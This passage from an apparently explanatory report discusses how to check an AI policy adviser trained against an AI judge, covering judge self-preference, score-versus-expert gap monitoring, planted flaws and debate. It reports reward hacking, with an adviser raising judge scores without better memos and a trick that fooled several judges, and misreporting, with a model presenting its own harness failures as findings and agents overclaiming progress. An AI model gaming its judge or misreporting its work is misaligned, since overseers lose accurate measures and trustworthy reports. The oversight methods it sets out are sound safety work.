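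These participants were not experts grading memos, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic. But if experts are at all like the participants, they will give higher ratings to memos that contain more claims, whether or not the claims are true. The developer can limit the memos' length and have clerks check their factual claims before the experts see them.

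The timing of the rating may matter too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Experts who score a memo right after reading it are scoring when any persuasive effect is strongest. The developer could ask for a second score on a sample of memos a few weeks later and see whether scores fall more for the adviser's most persuasive memos than for the others.

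Using an AI model as the judge avoids human weaknesses, but the model may favor its own work. That isn't a bias if its work is better, so a test of self-preference needs independent evidence of quality, such as a professional standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Any of these models would be showing a bias if it preferred its own output on those tasks to human work that met the standard.

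Models can also misjudge what they have done. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from an earlier round of the same project, describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported the failures as a key finding about those models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that AI agents achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a training method that people had invented, and they warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

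The judge and the adviser should therefore not be copies of the same model. Using models from different companies is safer but not enough, since the trick that Llama learned from a Qwen judge also fooled two OpenAI models. The developer should include memos by human officials in the judge's test set, some that experts consider better than the adviser's and some they consider worse, and count how often the judge picks the adviser's memo when experts think the official's is better.

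### Checks to run during and after training

The first thing to monitor is the gap between the judge's scores and new human scores. At regular intervals, held-out experts score a fresh sample of the adviser's memos on the judge's scale. The figures below are invented.

| Training steps | Judge's average score | Held-out experts' average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
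| 200 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Up to step 200, the experts agree that the memos are improving, though by less than the judge's scores imply. After that, the adviser is learning to raise the judge's scores without writing better memos. If each check uses 50 memos and scores vary by about 2 points, the difference between two of the experts' averages has a standard error of 0.4. The drop from 6.3 to 6.2 could therefore easily be chance, while the drop to 5.4 is probably real. At 43 minutes a memo and $150 an hour, the five checks would cost about $27,000.

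The developer should write a stopping rule before training begins, because a team that sees its judge's scores rising will be tempted to continue. One possible rule is to stop if the experts' average score fails to rise at two checks in a row while the judge's keeps rising, and to go back to the version from before the first of those checks. In the table, this means stopping at step 400 and using the model from step 200. The developer can then collect new ratings on the latest memos, update the judge and resume training. If the judge's and experts' scores diverge sooner each time, more rounds of the same training are unlikely to help.

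Some of these experts should come from outside the circle that gave the training labels. They should also score a few memos from before training, mixed in unmarked, so that a panel that has become stricter doesn't make the adviser look worse. If the developer uses these experts' scores to decide when to stop training, the chosen version's score will tend to be too high. For example, if 16 versions of the adviser are equally good and each average score has a standard error of 0.28, the highest average will be about 0.5 points too high by chance. The developer should therefore have a second group of experts score new memos from the chosen version before reporting how good it is.

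Planted flaws test for problems that a panel's average score can't reveal. The developer adds known flaws to some of the adviser's memos and checks whether the experts notice them and the judge lowers its score. Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on supervising AI measures only whether a judge rejects a flawed answer, which the judge may do for the wrong reason. Their collection of questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban marks the actual errors, so researchers can check whether a judge found them. Raters of the testing memo should likewise have to name the flaw. The planted flaws should include omissions, such as the missing staffing plan, as well as false statements, because this panel tends to miss omissions.

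Faults that the adviser makes by itself matter more, but nobody knows how many there are. Two reviewers working separately can estimate this number. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so the 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30, of which the two have found 25. If the reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the true total will be higher than this estimate, so at least one of them should have a different background and plenty of time.

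To test for conclusion bias, the developer can give the judge the four versions of each memo that the panel scored in its audit. Running the judge costs little, so the developer can test it on thousands of these and compare the result with the panel's. If the panel adds 1.6 points for a familiar recommendation and the judge adds 2.5, training has made the bias worse. The adviser should stop recommending the requirement when only the loss from delay changes, from 3 units to 8, and the developer should count how often it does so before and after training. An adviser that changed its recommendation in 80% of such cases before training and 60% afterwards has learned to favour a conclusion, even if the experts like its memos more.

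Finally, someone should read the highest-scoring memos. Liu and colleagues discovered the invented policies by reading the answers, which two strong AI judges had already approved.

### Debate, smaller tasks and checkable tasks

If these checks show that raters miss too much, the developer can have the memos judged through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. For the testing memo, the system arguing against the requirement would have a reason to bring up the staffing problem. Recchia and colleagues report that in early experiments judges reached the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing from a single system that might be arguing for a wrong answer. Most of those experiments used questions with known answers, such as reading comprehension. On harder questions, debate may reward the answer that is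 easiest to defend, and two systems with the same training may both overlook staffing. Both sides should have the same strict word limit, because persuasion seems to depend heavily on the number of claims.

Splitting the task means having people judge smaller parts and combining the results, as the developer already does by sending legal claims to lawyers. This helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some parts will still need judgment that experts lack, and that the parts depend on one another. Suppose five pieces of evidence that testing works would each multiply the odds by 3. If they are independent, they turn even odds into 243 to 1. If all five come from companies that volunteered for trials, and careful companies are the ones that volunteer, the true odds may be closer to 3 to 1, so a panel could judge each piece correctly and still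 get the total badly wrong.

The third approach is to train on tasks that programs or events can check, such as forecasts and consistent reasoning, and hope that the skill carries over to whole memos. This avoids raters' biases during training. Yamin and colleagues' coherence training carried over to new subjects, but the tests on those subjects also measured coherence. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training on ever more checkable tasks will be enough. They think models became good at writing because people can judge writing, which people can't do for the hardest parts of strategic advice. Without some way to judge the memos, nobody can directly confirm that the skill has carried over.

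Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing all three approaches on tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't. The developer could have three groups of generalists supervise an adviser's legal analysis, one through debate, one by breaking the analysis into smaller questions and one by training the adviser on checkable legal tasks. A fourth group would only rate the analysis. Lawyers who took no part would then grade the results. If one approach brings its adviser closest to the lawyers' standard, the developer has some reason to use it where even specialists' judgment is doubtful.
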